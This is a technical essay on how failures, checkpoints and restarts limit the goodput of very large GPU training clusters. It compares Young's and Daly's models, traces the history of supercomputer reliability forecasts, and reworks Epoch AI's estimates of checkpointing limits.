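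Daly checked both models against a simulated job with 500 hours of work, in which each checkpoint took 5 minutes and each restart took 10. With failures a day apart, both models matched the simulation. At 6 hours the first-order model began to diverge from it, and at 15 minutes that model failed entirely, while the fuller model still agreed almost exactly. In that last case, the fuller model gave a best interval of 9.1 minutes and predicted that the 500 hours of work would take about 2,500 hours.

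Even so, Young's rule for choosing the interval holds up much better than the first-order estimate of the loss. Daly found that a version of it, √(2cM) − c, never makes the job more than 5% longer than the best interval would. (If c is more than half of M, this version sets t equal to M instead.)

Dividing T by the total time gives the goodput:

goodput = t / [M e^(R/M) (e^((t+c)/M) − 1)]

Now suppose that engineers make checkpoints cheaper and cheaper. As c shrinks, so does the best t, though more slowly, and the time spent on saving and repeating both go to zero. For very small t and c, M(e^((t+c)/M) − 1) is almost equal to t, which leaves

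goodput → e^(−R/M)

Even continuous checkpointing that took no time would not reduce the time lost to restarts. If a restart takes R hours, the cluster is training at a given moment only if no failure has struck in the past R hours. For random failures that occur on average every M hours, the probability of that is e^(−R/M).

### How the losses grow with the cluster

Because M = m/N, where m is the number of GPU-hours per interruption, the checkpoint loss (from saving and repeating work) is √(2cN/m) and the restart loss is RN/m. If c and R stay fixed, using 100 times as many GPUs multiplies the checkpoint loss by 10 and the restart loss by 100. With the Llama 3 values, the restart loss exceeds the checkpoint loss above about 10,000 GPUs.

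The table keeps c at 2.43 seconds, R at 5 minutes and m at 50,000 GPU-hours.

| | 16,384 GPUs | 100,000 GPUs | 1 million GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean time between failures, M | 3.05 hours | 30 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Best interval, √(2cM) | 3.9 minutes | 94 seconds | 30 seconds |
| Saving and repeating, √(2c/M) | 2.1% | 5.2% | 16.4% |
| Restart, R/M | 2.7% | 16.7% | 167% |
| Goodput, first-order formula | 95.2% | 78.1% | Below zero |
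| Goodput, Daly's formula | 95.3% | 80.3% | 16.0% |
| Goodput with perfect checkpoints, e^(−R/M) | 97.3% | 84.6% | 18.9% |

At a million GPUs, eliminating all the time spent saving checkpoints and repeating lost work would raise goodput by only 3 percentage points. Even with perfect checkpoints, 90% goodput would require each restart to take no more than 3.2 minutes at 100,000 GPUs and 19 seconds at a million.

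In practice, both c and R change with cluster size. Larger clusters usually train larger models, which raises c, but they may also have more bandwidth for saving them, which lowers it. Bougeret, Casanova and colleagues, in *Checkpointing strategies for parallel jobs*, distinguish two cases for a model of a given size. If the storage system is the bottleneck, c is constant, as in the table. If each processor's own connection is the bottleneck, c falls in proportion to 1/N. Because M falls at the same rate, the loss from saving and repeating work then stays at 2.1% at any size. The restart loss would stay constant only if R also fell in proportion to 1/N, but in practice R tends to rise with N.

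The first-order formula gives an impossible 167% because it adds a full restart for every interruption, including those that arrive during a restart. An interruption during a restart wastes only the part already done. At 100,000 GPUs, few restarts are interrupted, and the formula overestimates lost time by only 2 percentage points. At a million, the restart time R is longer than the mean time between interruptions M, so most restarts fail before they finish.

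Aupy, Robert and colleagues suggest that the checkpoint interval, the time to save a checkpoint and the restart time should each be at most 0.27 M, where M is the mean time between failures. An interval of that length has about a 3% chance of containing two or more failures. With the Llama 3 values, the restart time passes this limit at about 160,000 GPUs, while the interval doesn't reach it until 2.7 million. The first-order loss reaches 100% at about 530,000 GPUs, where Cappello and colleagues would conclude that the job had stopped progressing, but Daly's formula still gives slow progress.

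Salpekar and colleagues make the same simplification when they warn that a 10-minute restart every 18 minutes leaves only 44% of the time for training. That is correct if failures come exactly 18 minutes apart. If they come at random, on average 18 minutes apart, the share left is e^(−10/18), or 57%, before subtracting the time spent saving checkpoints and repeating lost work.

### Failures that are not exponential

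The exponential model assumes that a failure is equally likely in every hour, but Young already knew that real failures cluster, because "you think you have the cause of the failure fixed ...".

Researchers usually model the time between failures with a Weibull distribution, in which the chance of surviving for time x is e^(−(x/a)^k), where a sets the scale and k sets the shape. When k = 1, this is the exponential distribution. When k is below 1, the risk is highest just after a failure and then declines. Bougeret and colleagues list published values of k from real systems, from 0.33 to 0.78.

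They also prove that equal intervals are best for exponential failures, as practitioners had long assumed. When k is below 1, the best intervals need not be equal. It makes sense to save often right after a failure and less often once the system has run for a while without one.

The average loss in Young's formula remains fairly accurate despite this complication. Cappello and colleagues point out that a failure destroys half an interval on average whatever the distribution, as long as the timing of failures is unrelated to the timing of saves. People can break that condition by choosing when to stop a job. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports an average loss of 0.98 hours across 23 runs that ended abnormally on a 504-GPU cluster. That is close to half the 2.2-hour interval between saves in one stage of the training, but the average combines losses of 3 to 6 minutes, where operators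 had stopped the job just after a save, with losses of 2 to 3 hours from unexpected failures.

Two sets of simulations gave seemingly conflicting results on how much it matters that failures follow a Weibull distribution. El-Sayed and Schroeder replayed 23,600 failures from 20 Los Alamos systems, with checkpoints that took from 20 seconds to an hour. In most cases the time wasted with Young's interval was within 2% of the time wasted with the best fixed interval, and systems with strongly non-exponential failures did no worse than the others. Adapting the interval to the time since the last failure gained almost nothing. Using a statistical model of how failures cluster did better, but reduced the waste by only 4% on average.

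Aupy, Robert and colleagues instead simulated artificial failures on 524,288 processors, with a nominal M of 125 minutes and checkpoints that took 10 minutes each. With exponential failures and Young's interval, the job took 11.7 days. With Weibull failures of shape 0.5, it took 171.8 days, longer than the 125.5 days it took on an eighth as many processors.

Most of this difference comes from using the wrong value of M rather than from clustering. The simulated processors were a year old when the job began, and their average time between failures was 125 years. For a Weibull distribution with shape 0.5, parts that young fail about eight times as often as the long-run average. The true M was therefore closer to 16 minutes than to 125 minutes. If M is set to 16 minutes and the interval is unchanged, Daly's exponential formula gives about 200 days, which is close to the simulated result. An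 interval chosen for the true M would have shortened the job to roughly 56 days.

So operators should estimate M from recent failures on their own cluster, especially when it is new. In El-Sayed and Schroeder's tests, a simple moving average over the past 30 days or more did about as well as knowing the system's true lifetime average in advance, and slightly better on two systems whose failure rates changed a lot.

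### Failures during a restart

In Daly's model, failures can happen at any time, and a failure during a restart means the restart has to begin again. Other models split the restart into a downtime, when failures can't happen, and a recovery, when they can. If failures couldn't happen at any point in the restart, the job would alternate between training for M on average and restarting for R, and perfect checkpoints would give a goodput of M/(M + R) instead of e^(−R/M).

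The choice of formula hardly matters at 100,000 GPUs, where the two give 85.7% and 84.6%, but at a million they give 37.5% and 18.9%. Real restarts fall somewhere between the two. If a second machine breaks while the job waits for a replacement for the first, and operators can replace both at once, the second failure may add little delay. Once the machines have begun reconnecting and loading the checkpoint, another failure is more likely to force them to start again.

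A delay in detecting a fault has the same effect as a longer downtime. Aupy, Benoit and colleagues show that it adds to the time lost to every failure but doesn't change the best checkpoint interval.

### Saving in the background

Young assumed that the job stops until the save is complete. Modern systems often copy the state quickly, then write it to storage while training continues. According to *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (2024), the whole save may take several minutes on a large system, but it typically pauses the job for only seconds. In Young's formula, c is the length of that pause.

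*Optimal Checkpointing Period* (Aupy, Benoit and colleagues, 2013) models a save of total length C during which the job still does a fraction ω of its normal work. The save then delays the job by only (1 − ω)C. But the checkpoint records the state at the start of the save, so it leaves out the work done during the save, ωC. On average, each failure therefore loses ωC of work in addition to the usual half interval.

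If a save takes a minute in all and stops training for 2.43 seconds, the extra loss per failure is about 58 seconds. This adds 0.5 percentage points to the share of time lost for Llama 3, and 3.2 points for 100,000 GPUs. Like the restart loss, this extra loss grows in proportion to N, and saving more often doesn't reduce it. If one save must finish before the next begins, the interval also can't be shorter than the save. At 100,000 GPUs, a background save that took two minutes would be longer than the best interval of 94 seconds.

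### Failures that someone sees coming

If monitoring software could predict a failure, the job could save just beforehand and lose almost no work. Two numbers describe such a predictor. Recall, r, is the share of failures that it predicts, and precision, p, is the share of its predictions that come true. Aupy, Robert and colleagues (2012), in *Impact of fault prediction on checkpointing strategies*, show that when the job acts on every prediction, the loss is approximately

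L(t) = c/t + (1 − r)t/(2M) + R/M + (r/p)c/M

The last term accounts for the time spent on the extra saves, including those for false alarms. The best interval becomes √(2cM/(1 − r)), which is Young's rule with only the unpredicted failures counted.

One published failure predictor had a recall of 85% and a precision of 82%. With the Llama 3 values, it would reduce the loss from saving checkpoints and repeating lost work from 2.1% to about 0.8%. The restart loss would stay at 2.7%, because the job would still have to restart after each failure. Moving the work to another machine before a predicted failure would avoid the restart as well. If each move took a minute, the combined loss from restarts and moves would be about 1%.

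Recall matters more than precision because a false alarm causes one unnecessary save, while a missed failure loses half an interval of work and requires a restart. In the 2013 simulations with exponential failures, this predictor shortened the job by 8% on 65,536 processors and 19% on 524,288.

Those simulations made the strong assumption that each warning came early enough for a save. Another predictor in the same paper's survey caught 40% of failures 10 seconds ahead, 20% a minute ahead and 3% ten minutes ahead. Ten seconds would be enough for a 2.4-second save but hardly enough to move the work elsewhere. Relying on warnings would have helped little on Ma and colleagues' cluster, where serious failures came almost at random.

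The same change to Young's rule applies whenever a job can survive some failures without going back to a checkpoint. *Leto* (2026) describes a system that recovers from many faults on the surviving hardware. If it handles a share h of failures this way, only the rest force a reload, so M/(1 − h) replaces M in the formula. With h at 90%, the best interval is 3.2 times as long, and the loss from saving checkpoints and repeating work falls by a factor of 3.2. How much the restart loss falls depends on how long the other chips wait during each recovery.

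## The forecast that failures would stall supercomputers

In the late 2000s, before AI companies had the same debate, several research groups in scientific computing calculated that the largest supercomputers would soon spend most of their time saving checkpoints and recovering from failures. Some expected the share of useful work to approach zero. Machines as fast as the ones they had in mind now exist, and the predicted drop in useful work mostly didn't happen.

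### The Los Alamos records

The forecast started from unusually good data. From June 1996, Los Alamos National Laboratory required its system administrators to log every failure they dealt with. *A large-scale study of failures in high-performance computing systems* (Schroeder and Gibson, 2006) analysed nine years of these logs, covering about 23,000 failures on 22 systems. The systems had a total of 4,750 nodes (servers) and 24,101 processors.

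One system failed 17 times a year and another 1,159 times, mostly because they differed in size. Failure rates per processor were much closer, especially among systems built from the same type of hardware. Machines of one type ranged from 128 to 1,024 nodes, yet all except two early installations failed at a similar rate per processor. Schroeder and Gibson concluded that failures grow roughly in proportion to the number of processors, which is the same rule as M = m/N for GPU clusters.

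The system with 1,159 failures a year failed every 7.6 hours on average. It had 4,096 processors, so this was one failure per 31,000 processor-hours. Nearly two decades later, Meta's RSC-1 cluster had almost the same rate per GPU, with one failure per 29,500 GPU-hours. The match is partly luck, since the Los Alamos system's processors had a design flaw.

Hardware caused between 30% and more than 60% of failures, depending on the type of system, and software caused 5 to 24%. On most types of system, administrators never found the cause of 20 to 30% of failures. Memory alone accounted for more than 10% of the failures on every system.

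The times between failures did not follow the exponential curve. On one large system, a Weibull distribution with shape 0.78 fitted the later years well, so the risk of another failure was highest just after one had occurred. No standard distribution fitted that system's early years, because two or more nodes often failed at once, which made more than 30% of the gaps zero. Failure rates usually fell within months of a system entering service, but on two types of system they rose for nearly 20 months first. Schroeder and Gibson think this happened because these were the first machines of their kind at the laboratory, and users took a long time to bring over the programs that exposed the bugs.

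Repairs took almost six hours on average, though half took less than an hour, and bigger systems did not take longer to repair. A stopped job did not have to wait for the repair, because the operators restarted it on other nodes.

### From 1,000 failures a year to one every ten minutes

In 2007, Gibson, Schroeder and Digney used these findings in *Failure tolerance in petascale computers* to project how often future machines would fail. (Petascale machines perform 10¹⁵ operations per second.) *On the Viability of Checkpoint Compression for Extreme Scale Fault Tolerance*, by Ibtesham, Arnold and colleagues, reports their conclusion that if machines kept growing as they had, within a few years the largest would fail more than once every 10 minutes.

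The argument depends on the number of processor chips continuing to rise, which looked like a safe assumption in 2011. Ibtesham and colleagues counted 223 of the world's 500 fastest computers with more than 8,192 cores (the processing units on a chip), up from 15 five years earlier. They expected machines with tens to hundreds of millions of cores within the decade.

The forecast also depends on each chip staying about as reliable as before. At a constant rate of one failure per 31,000 processor-hours, a machine with about 186,000 processors would fail every 10 minutes on average.

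Finally, the forecast depends on checkpoints not getting any quicker. A larger machine has more memory to save, so faster storage may only keep checkpoint times from rising. Ferreira, Stearley and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Viability of Process Replication Reliability for Exascale Systems* (2011), put the time at about 20 minutes both on ASCI Red, a supercomputer from a decade earlier, and on the leading machines of their own day.

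Under these conditions, a job would make almost no progress. If failures come every 10 minutes on average, a 20-minute save has only a 14% chance of finishing. If a restart also takes 20 minutes, Daly's formula gives a goodput of less than 1%. Ibtesham and colleagues cite studies that reached the same conclusion, with "useful work" approaching 0%.

### The worry about exascale

By then the target had moved to exascale machines, which perform 10¹⁸ operations per second. A 2008 report for DARPA, the US defence research agency, listed resilience among the main obstacles to building one, along with power, memory and concurrency, according to *Frontier* (Atchley, Zimmer and colleagues, 2023). In 2012, *Combining Partial Redundancy and Checkpointing for HPC* (Elliott, Kharbas and colleagues) still predicted failures every few minutes.

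Cappello and colleagues calculated the throughput of a whole machine running a mix of small and large jobs. With one failure per processor per year and one-minute checkpoints, the machine would deliver 76% of its capacity at 16,384 processors, 22% at 131,072 and 2.8% at about a million. The assumed failure rate was high, about 3.5 times that of the 4,096-processor machine at Los Alamos.

Ferreira and colleagues assumed that an exascale machine would be interrupted once an hour and would take 15 minutes to save a checkpoint. The job should then save every 27 minutes, and only 44% of its time would be useful. They thought this example generous, since other studies had suggested an interruption every 3 to 37 minutes. The 44% figure also seems to leave out the time spent restarting. Daly's formula gives about 45% if restarts take no time, and 35% if each takes 15 minutes.

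Faster storage could help, but it would be expensive. To get above 80%, they calculated, the machine would have to save a checkpoint in about one minute. If storage that takes 15 minutes to save a checkpoint uses a tenth of the machine's budget, storage 15 times as fast would cost 1.5 times the original budget. Everything else would still cost 0.9 times that budget, so storage would make up 63% of the new total.

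### Checkpoints at several levels

Multi-level checkpointing required fewer resources. A job saves often to fast storage close to the processors, such as a solid-state drive inside each node, and copies only some of those checkpoints to the shared file system. Most restarts can use a recent local copy. If that copy is gone, the job falls back to an older one.

The Scalable Checkpoint/Restart library (SCR), from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, manages checkpointing for scientific programs. *Checkpointing Tips* (Atchley, 2023), a talk for users of the Frontier supercomputer, describes copying every Nth checkpoint from each node's own drive to the shared file system. When a node crashes, its drive becomes unavailable too, so SCR can also keep copies outside that node's failure domain.

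Exascale planners had estimated that a disk and flash memory in every node would cut the time to save a checkpoint to between 4 minutes and 1 second. Ferreira and colleagues calculated that this would bring utilization to between 59% and 97%. But they had doubts about the hardware, because local disks add failures of their own and frequent checkpoints would wear out flash memory, which operators would have to replace across the machine.

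### Running every process twice

Ferreira and colleagues preferred duplication, with each process running on two nodes. A large scientific program runs as thousands of processes that exchange messages. If both nodes in a pair receive the same messages in the same order, the program survives the loss of either one. It has to go back to a checkpoint only when both have failed.

That takes surprisingly many failures. Ferreira and colleagues compare it to the birthday problem, which asks how many people must enter a room before two share a birthday. With n pairs of nodes, the expected number of failures before some pair has lost both members is about

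√(πn/2) + 2/3

For 200,000 pairs, the birthday formula gives 561 failures before the job stops. If each socket (one processor in its slot) fails once in five years, a job on 200,000 unduplicated sockets would stop every 13 minutes. With duplicates there are 400,000 sockets, and one fails every 6.6 minutes, but the job stops only about every 61 hours. The formula's count is a little low because a second fault may hit the member of a pair that is already dead, which does no harm. The true number of failures before the job stops is about 1.4 times as high.

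Duplication takes up half the machine, so it can never deliver more than 50% of the machine's capacity. It helps only where checkpointing alone would deliver less than that. With 15-minute checkpoints and restarts, this happens above 20,000 sockets, according to Ferreira and colleagues. Daly's formula is consistent with their result, giving about 53% for checkpointing alone at exactly 20,000 sockets.

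The software added little overhead. They ran four scientific programs on up to 2,048 pairs of nodes. With the better of two methods for synchronizing the copies, the worst slowdown at that size was 2.2%, and they extrapolated to 4.9% for 200,000 sockets. The other method slowed one program by nearly 20% because it sent every message twice.

The break-even point was far more sensitive to the hardware. If each socket lasted more than 50 years between failures, duplication was the worse choice at every size they expected an exascale machine to have. It was also worse for most of the possible designs if storage could write 30 TB per second, but it was nearly always better at 1 TB per second or less.

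### What the machines did

Titan, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, was the world's fastest computer in 2012 and had 18,688 GPUs. *Characterizing Faults, Errors, and Failures in Extreme-Scale Systems* (Engelmann, 2018) charts failures on Titan and other Oak Ridge machines from 2008 to 2015, drawing on a study by Gupta and colleagues. That study's figure for Titan works out to one failure every 14.5 hours.

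Slides from the Oak Ridge computing facility (OLCF, 2017) give a much longer mean time to interrupt, 327 hours in 2015 and 474 hours in 2016. These figures almost certainly count only outages of the whole machine. A node failure that kills one large job leaves the rest of Titan running, so they would not include it.

In June 2022, Frontier, also at Oak Ridge, became the first machine to pass 10¹⁸ operations per second on the standard benchmark. It has 9,408 nodes and 37,632 GPUs. That autumn, Oak Ridge's Whitt said that the time between failures on a system of this size "is hours, it's not days" (insideHPC, *Frontier Testing and Tuning Problems Downplayed by Oak Ridge*, 2022).

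Atchley's advice to Frontier's users assumed one failure every 5 hours and storage that absorbs about 2 TB per second. Jobs on the full machine should save about once an hour, and jobs on a fifth of it about every two hours. Young's rule, run backwards, shows what kind of checkpoint this implies:

c = t²/(2M) = 1²/(2 × 5) = 0.1 hours

or 6 minutes. A full-machine job would then lose about a fifth of its time to saving and repeated work, and a job on a fifth of the machine about 9%. Those are substantial losses, but nowhere near the forecast.

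Frontier did worse in tests of large jobs. *Multi-stage Approach for Identifying Defective Hardware in Frontier*, by Hagerty, Warner and Webb, describes two campaigns to find defective parts. The first, between September 2022 and January 2023, used LAMMPS, a molecular simulation program known to trigger hardware failures. Of 50 one-hour jobs on 4,096 nodes, 17 failed. When the GPU memory ran at a lower frequency, 11 of 50 failed. Each job used 16,384 GPUs, as many as Llama 3's largest. The results correspond to about 39,000 GPU-hours per interruption at the higher memory frequency and 66,000 at the lower one.

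The second campaign used HACC, a simulation of the evolution of the universe, from June 2023 to January 2024. In the two phases with jobs of 2,500 nodes, or 10,000 GPUs, Hagerty and colleagues recorded 35 failures in 148 jobs of 75 to 90 minutes. If each failure ended one job, the exponential model gives

M ≈ 1.375 hours / −ln(1 − 35/148) ≈ 5.1 hours

for a job of that size, and about 81 minutes for all of Frontier.

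| Machine | Chips counted | Time between failures | Chip-hours per failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos, the system with most failures (Schroeder and Gibson) | 4,096 processors | 7.6 hours | 31,000 |
| Titan (Engelmann) | 18,688 GPUs | 14.5 hours | 271,000 |
| Frontier, planning assumption (Atchley) | 37,632 GPUs | 5 hours | 188,000 |
| Frontier, HACC tests (Hagerty and colleagues) | 10,000 GPUs | 5.1 hours | 51,000 |
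| Llama 3, 2024 | 16,384 GPUs | 3.1 hours | 50,700 |

The two Frontier rows differ by a factor of almost four. Atchley counts node failures, while the HACC figure also includes file-system errors and unexplained stops. The HACC count is the relevant one for a user whose job has just failed, though it may overstate what ordinary users met because it comes from a campaign meant to find faults. With an interruption every 81 minutes and 6-minute checkpoints, a full-machine job would spend about two thirds of its time on new work, before subtracting the time for restarts.

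The last two rows nearly match, which is probably partly a coincidence, since the GPUs come from different makers and the counting rules differ. Still, the match suggests that scientific and AI machines of the same period fail at broadly similar rates.

Frontier became more reliable with maintenance. Hagerty and colleagues traced a run of power faults to one part. After a campaign to replace it, the number of these faults fell from 20 in one phase to 5 in a later one, which they call a 75% reduction. The later jobs were much smaller, however, so faults per node probably fell by closer to half.

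### Why the projection missed

The number of chips grew less than expected. Frontier has twice as many GPUs as Titan but is at least 40 times as fast. Exascale planners had suggested up to 200,000 sockets, whereas Frontier has 47,040 GPUs and CPUs combined. Designers got most of the extra speed by making each chip faster. If failures depend on the number of chips, as the Los Alamos records indicated, that speed came without extra interruptions.

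Assuming constant reliability per chip was reasonable. Titan did much better than the Los Alamos machine, but Frontier then did worse. Hagerty and colleagues report that Frontier's hardware fails more often than that of its predecessor, Summit, and point to GPUs with twice the power draw, four times the memory and smaller circuits. Counting rules vary too much between the rows of the table to establish a precise trend, but there is no sign of the steady improvement that would have solved the problem on its own.

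Checkpoints got shorter even though memory grew faster than storage speed. Writing all 9.2 PB of Frontier's memory at 2 TB per second would take 77 minutes, nearly four times the 20 minutes older machines needed. Atchley's advice implies checkpoints of 6 minutes, long enough to write about 720 TB, or 8% of the memory. Ferreira and colleagues had described checkpoints that contain most of the memory, but a program that saves only what it needs to restart avoids most of that writing time.

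Multi-level checkpointing contributed less than its advocates had hoped, at least at first. SCR was not ready on Frontier in February 2023, although the potential gain was large. 720 TB spread over 9,408 nodes is 77 GB per node, which a local drive writing 2 GB per second could save in 38 seconds. Under Atchley's other assumptions, that would cut the share of time lost from about 20% to 6.5%. Atchley doesn't suggest duplication, which would take up half the machine and make no sense when around 80% of a job's time was still useful.

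### How far AI training resembles this

The confident forecast that failures would stall supercomputers was wrong, which is some reason to distrust a similar forecast for AI. But supercomputers avoided the problem mainly by using faster chips rather than many more of them, whereas AI developers are doing both. Meta's Prometheus cluster already has many times as many GPUs as Llama 3's training used, and it may reach a million. Frontier's record is weak evidence of how a job 25 times its size would run.

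Scientific users also seldom ask for the whole machine, and a job that uses a fifth of a machine is exposed to only a fifth of its failures. Oak Ridge calls a job "leadership-class" if it needs more than 20% of Frontier, and such jobs can run for at most 24 hours. *Analyzing a Lifetime of Failures on a Cray XC40 Supercomputer* (Brown, Mallick and colleagues, 2025) describes the fortnightly "Big Run Mondays" at Argonne National Laboratory, when operators closed the Theta supercomputer to ordinary users for maintenance and special runs.

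Schroeder and Gibson note that many Los Alamos simulations needed months of computing. Splitting a simulation into 24-hour jobs limits how long it can run without a planned stop, but doesn't change how many failures it has per hour.

By default, Frontier's scheduler kills a job that loses a node and sends it to the back of the queue. The job's owner may wait a long time, but other people's jobs use the nodes meanwhile. Atchley's workaround is to request a few extra nodes and have the job's script relaunch the program from its latest checkpoint, which worked for small jobs but perhaps not for the largest. When a single training run occupies an AI cluster for months, no other jobs are waiting to use the idle chips, so every minute spent restarting is lost on all of them.

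In other respects, AI training has an easier problem. Llama 3's checkpoint is about 1/150 the size of the Frontier checkpoint implied by Atchley's hourly saves. The exascale literature focused mostly on the time needed to write a checkpoint, but large AI runs lose more time to restarts.

AI training also has some of the redundancy that Ferreira and colleagues wanted to add, since every replica of the model holds the full set of weights. If one replica fails and the software allows it, the others can continue for some steps by averaging the gradient over less data, and the result still points in roughly the right direction. A physics simulation usually gives each processor a different region of space, so when one fails, its neighbours need boundary values that no other processor has.

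## Whether saving the model can become the limit

Exascale planners worried most about the time needed to write a checkpoint. For AI training, Epoch AI concludes that saving checkpoints won't limit the largest runs in the near or medium term. That conclusion is sound, but it doesn't cover restarts, and the margin is much smaller than the published numbers suggest.

### Epoch AI's argument

The argument starts from Llama 3, with one failure per 50,000 GPU-hours and a checkpoint that takes about 2.5 seconds to write at 2 TB per second. Epoch AI puts the limit at the size where the mean time between failures, M, has fallen to the checkpoint cost, c:

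N = 50,000 hours / 2.5 seconds = 72 million GPUs

It rounds this to 70 million. The model stays at 405 billion parameters, and the storage stays as fast as it was in 2024.

The next step is to save the checkpoint to memory instead of storage. Each GPU sends its part of the checkpoint to four other GPUs over a link that carries 50 GB per second. If the part is 4 GB, the save takes 4 × 4 / 50 = 0.32 seconds, and the limit rises to about 560 million GPUs. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives a range of 1 MB to 4 GB per GPU. The top of that range is a fair choice because a save lasts until the GPU with the most to send has finished, although an even split over 16,384 GPUs would give each only 0.3 GB.

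Nobody would train a 405-billion-parameter model on millions of GPUs, so in the last step the model grows with the cluster. Epoch AI uses the Chinchilla rule of about 20 training tokens per parameter. Training compute is then 120P² for a model with P parameters, so P grows with the square root of compute. The limit is 94 billion GPUs if the network's total bandwidth grows with the square root of the number of GPUs, and 9 sextillion if bandwidth grows in proportion to the number of GPUs.

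### What a job does at the limit

A job that fails every 2.5 seconds and needs 2.5 seconds to save the model does very little training. Daly's formula gives a goodput of 16% before counting restart time. A fuller model in Epoch AI's appendix gives a higher figure, 37%, because it leaves out failures during a save. If each restart took ten seconds, Daly's formula would give 0.3%.

A more useful limit is the size at which saving and repeating lost work take up a tenth of the cluster's time. By Young's formula that happens when √(2c/M) = 0.1, or

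M = 200c

With c at 2.5 seconds, M is 500 seconds, and a job reaches that at about 360,000 GPUs. This limit is 1/200 of the published one and below the million GPUs Meta expects Prometheus to have. It applies only if training stops during each save.

None of these limits includes restart time. Epoch AI estimates that Llama 3 needed about 5 minutes to recover, but doesn't use this estimate in its argument. Replacing the 2.5-second save with the 5-minute recovery in Epoch AI's definition would put the limit at 600,000 GPUs.

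### The missing training time

The step from cluster size to model size contains an error. Epoch AI's formula is

P = √(N × peak speed × MFU / 120) ≈ 2 million × √N

Peak speed is in FLOP per second and the formula doesn't multiply it by the length of the run, so the expression under the root is the compute that the cluster performs in one second. As published, the formula gives a model size of about 260 million parameters for 16,384 GPUs, roughly 1/1,600 the size of the model Meta trained on that many.

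A 90-day run lasts 7.8 million seconds. Including that time multiplies P by about 2,800, so that

P ≈ 5.7 billion × √N

For 16,384 GPUs this gives 725 billion parameters, which is at least the right order of magnitude. Developers often train smaller models on more data than the Chinchilla rule recommends, because smaller models are cheaper to run.

Under the pessimistic assumption about bandwidth, the correction lengthens each save from 0.002 to 5.4 seconds. The limit falls from 94 billion GPUs to about 33 million, and the loss reaches 10% at about 166,000 GPUs. If bandwidth grows in proportion to the number of GPUs, the limit falls from 9 sextillion to about 1.1 quadrillion, and the loss reaches 10% at 27 billion. These corrected figures are not Epoch AI's own.

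The table compares four ways of saving the model, using the corrected model sizes. The figures come from Daly's formula and assume one interruption every 50,000 GPU-hours, no restart time, and a pause in training during each save.

| | 16,384 GPUs | 100,000 GPUs | 1 million GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters after 90 days of training | 0.7 trillion | 1.8 trillion | 5.7 trillion |
| Checkpoint size | 8.7 TB | 21 TB | 68 TB |
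| Loss, storage fixed at 2 TB per second | 2.8% | 10.5% | 50% |
| Loss, storage speed in proportion to GPUs | 2.8% | 4.4% | 7.7% |
| Loss, four copies in memory, bandwidth grows with √N | 3.1% | 7.6% | 23% |
| Loss, four copies in memory, bandwidth in proportion to GPUs | 0.3% | 0.4% | 0.8% |

The square-root assumption allows far less bandwidth than real networks provide. At 100,000 GPUs, it leaves each GPU about 1/316 of its link speed for sending copies. Salpekar and colleagues describe a network of more than 100,000 GPUs across several buildings, in which links within zones have only 2.8 times the capacity of links between zones. The last row is therefore the more realistic of the two for copies in memory.

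Storage could also keep up, but it would take many more servers. Llama 3's storage system used 7,500 servers to sustain 2 TB per second, with peaks of 7 TB per second, and bursts of checkpoint writes still saturated it for short periods. At the same ratio of servers to GPUs, a million GPUs would need about 460,000 servers, unless each server became faster.

Mixture-of-experts models have larger checkpoints than the Chinchilla rule suggests, since the rule counts only active parameters. Salpekar and colleagues mention a model with 2 trillion total parameters, whose checkpoint would take 12 seconds to write at 2 TB per second. If training stopped for each save, the share of time lost would reach 10% at 75,000 GPUs.

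So a 100,000-GPU run would lose a noticeable share of its time if it paused to write every checkpoint to 2024-era storage, but developers have mostly stopped saving that way.

### Copying while training continues

Weights and optimizer state don't change during the forward and backward passes, so a GPU can copy them to its server's ordinary memory (host memory) while it computes. The system in *DataStates-LLM* (2026) starts the next training step as soon as the job requests a checkpoint and copies the weights and optimizer state during that step's forward and backward passes. A background process then writes them from host memory to storage. The pipeline in the *Beam Model Technical Report* works much the same way, and its developers call the overhead negligible.

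Copying the checkpoint to host memory can be very quick. In Meta's system, a GPU takes about 60 milliseconds to fetch 1 GB of optimizer state from host memory. If copying in the other direction is as fast, each GPU could copy its 0.3 GB share of an evenly divided Llama 3 checkpoint in about 18 milliseconds, less than a hundredth of the time it takes to write the checkpoint to storage.

Overlapping the save with training also steadies the data centre's power draw. The Llama 3 team saw that draw swing by tens of megawatts when tens of thousands of GPUs paused together, for a checkpoint or another reason.

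The background write still takes as long as before and limits how often a job can save. *Anatomy of a Data Pipeline in Deep Learning Training* (2026) measured this with a 3-billion-parameter model. An ordinary save stopped training for 28.6 seconds and a background save for 8.4 seconds. But each write had to finish before the next save could begin, so background saving helped only when saves were more than about 32 steps apart with a fast local drive, or 86 steps with a network drive.

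Background copying can also slow training. In *FFTrainer*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that ordinary background saves made each training step take seven times as long, because the copies competed with training for the link between GPU and host memory. Saving during training adds little delay only if the system schedules its transfers around the job's own traffic.

### Copies in other servers' memory

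A copy in host memory survives a software crash but is lost if the server fails. *Gemini* (Wang, Jia and colleagues, 2023) therefore has each server also send its state to another server's host memory. (The system is unrelated to Google's Gemini models, though Google has described a similar method for training them.) The 16 servers in the paper had a combined network bandwidth of 6.4 terabits per second, compared with 20 gigabits per second to storage, and the network's total grows with each server added.

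Epoch AI proposed keeping the copies in GPU memory, reasoning that Llama 3's checkpoints left about 76 of each GPU's 80 GB free for other uses. But those uses fill most of that space, and Wang and colleagues found that a GPU usually had only a few hundred megabytes free during training. Host memory is larger, with 1,152 GB in each of their servers compared with 320 GB across its eight GPUs.

Their system cuts the state into small chunks and sends them when the training job leaves the network idle. In a test with a 40-billion-parameter model, sending everything at the start of a step made the step 10.1% longer. Sending it in the gaps through a single buffer added 3.5%, because each transfer had to wait for the receiving GPU to empty the buffer into host memory. Using four smaller buffers in turn almost eliminated the delay. For a 100-billion-parameter model on 128 GPUs, the whole save took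 under 3 seconds of a 62-second step.

Fetching a copy after a failure also took under 3 seconds. Full recovery from a hardware failure still took about 12 minutes, mostly to obtain a new server, convert the saved copies into files and warm up again.

#### How many copies are enough

The risk of losing data depends on where the copies are stored as well as how many there are. Suppose four servers keep two copies of all their data, and two of the servers fail at once. If the servers back each other up in pairs, two of the six possible combinations of failures destroy both copies of some data. If each server sends a copy of its data to the next one around a ring, four of the six do. In general, two random failures among n paired servers hit the same pair with probability 1/(n − 1), which is 6.7% for 16 servers and 0.008% for 12,500.

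Epoch AI calculates how often a run would lose every copy. If T is the length of the run, s the length of a step, k the number of copies and λ the rate at which a server fails, the expected number of such losses is

F = (T/s) × (N/k) × (λs)^k

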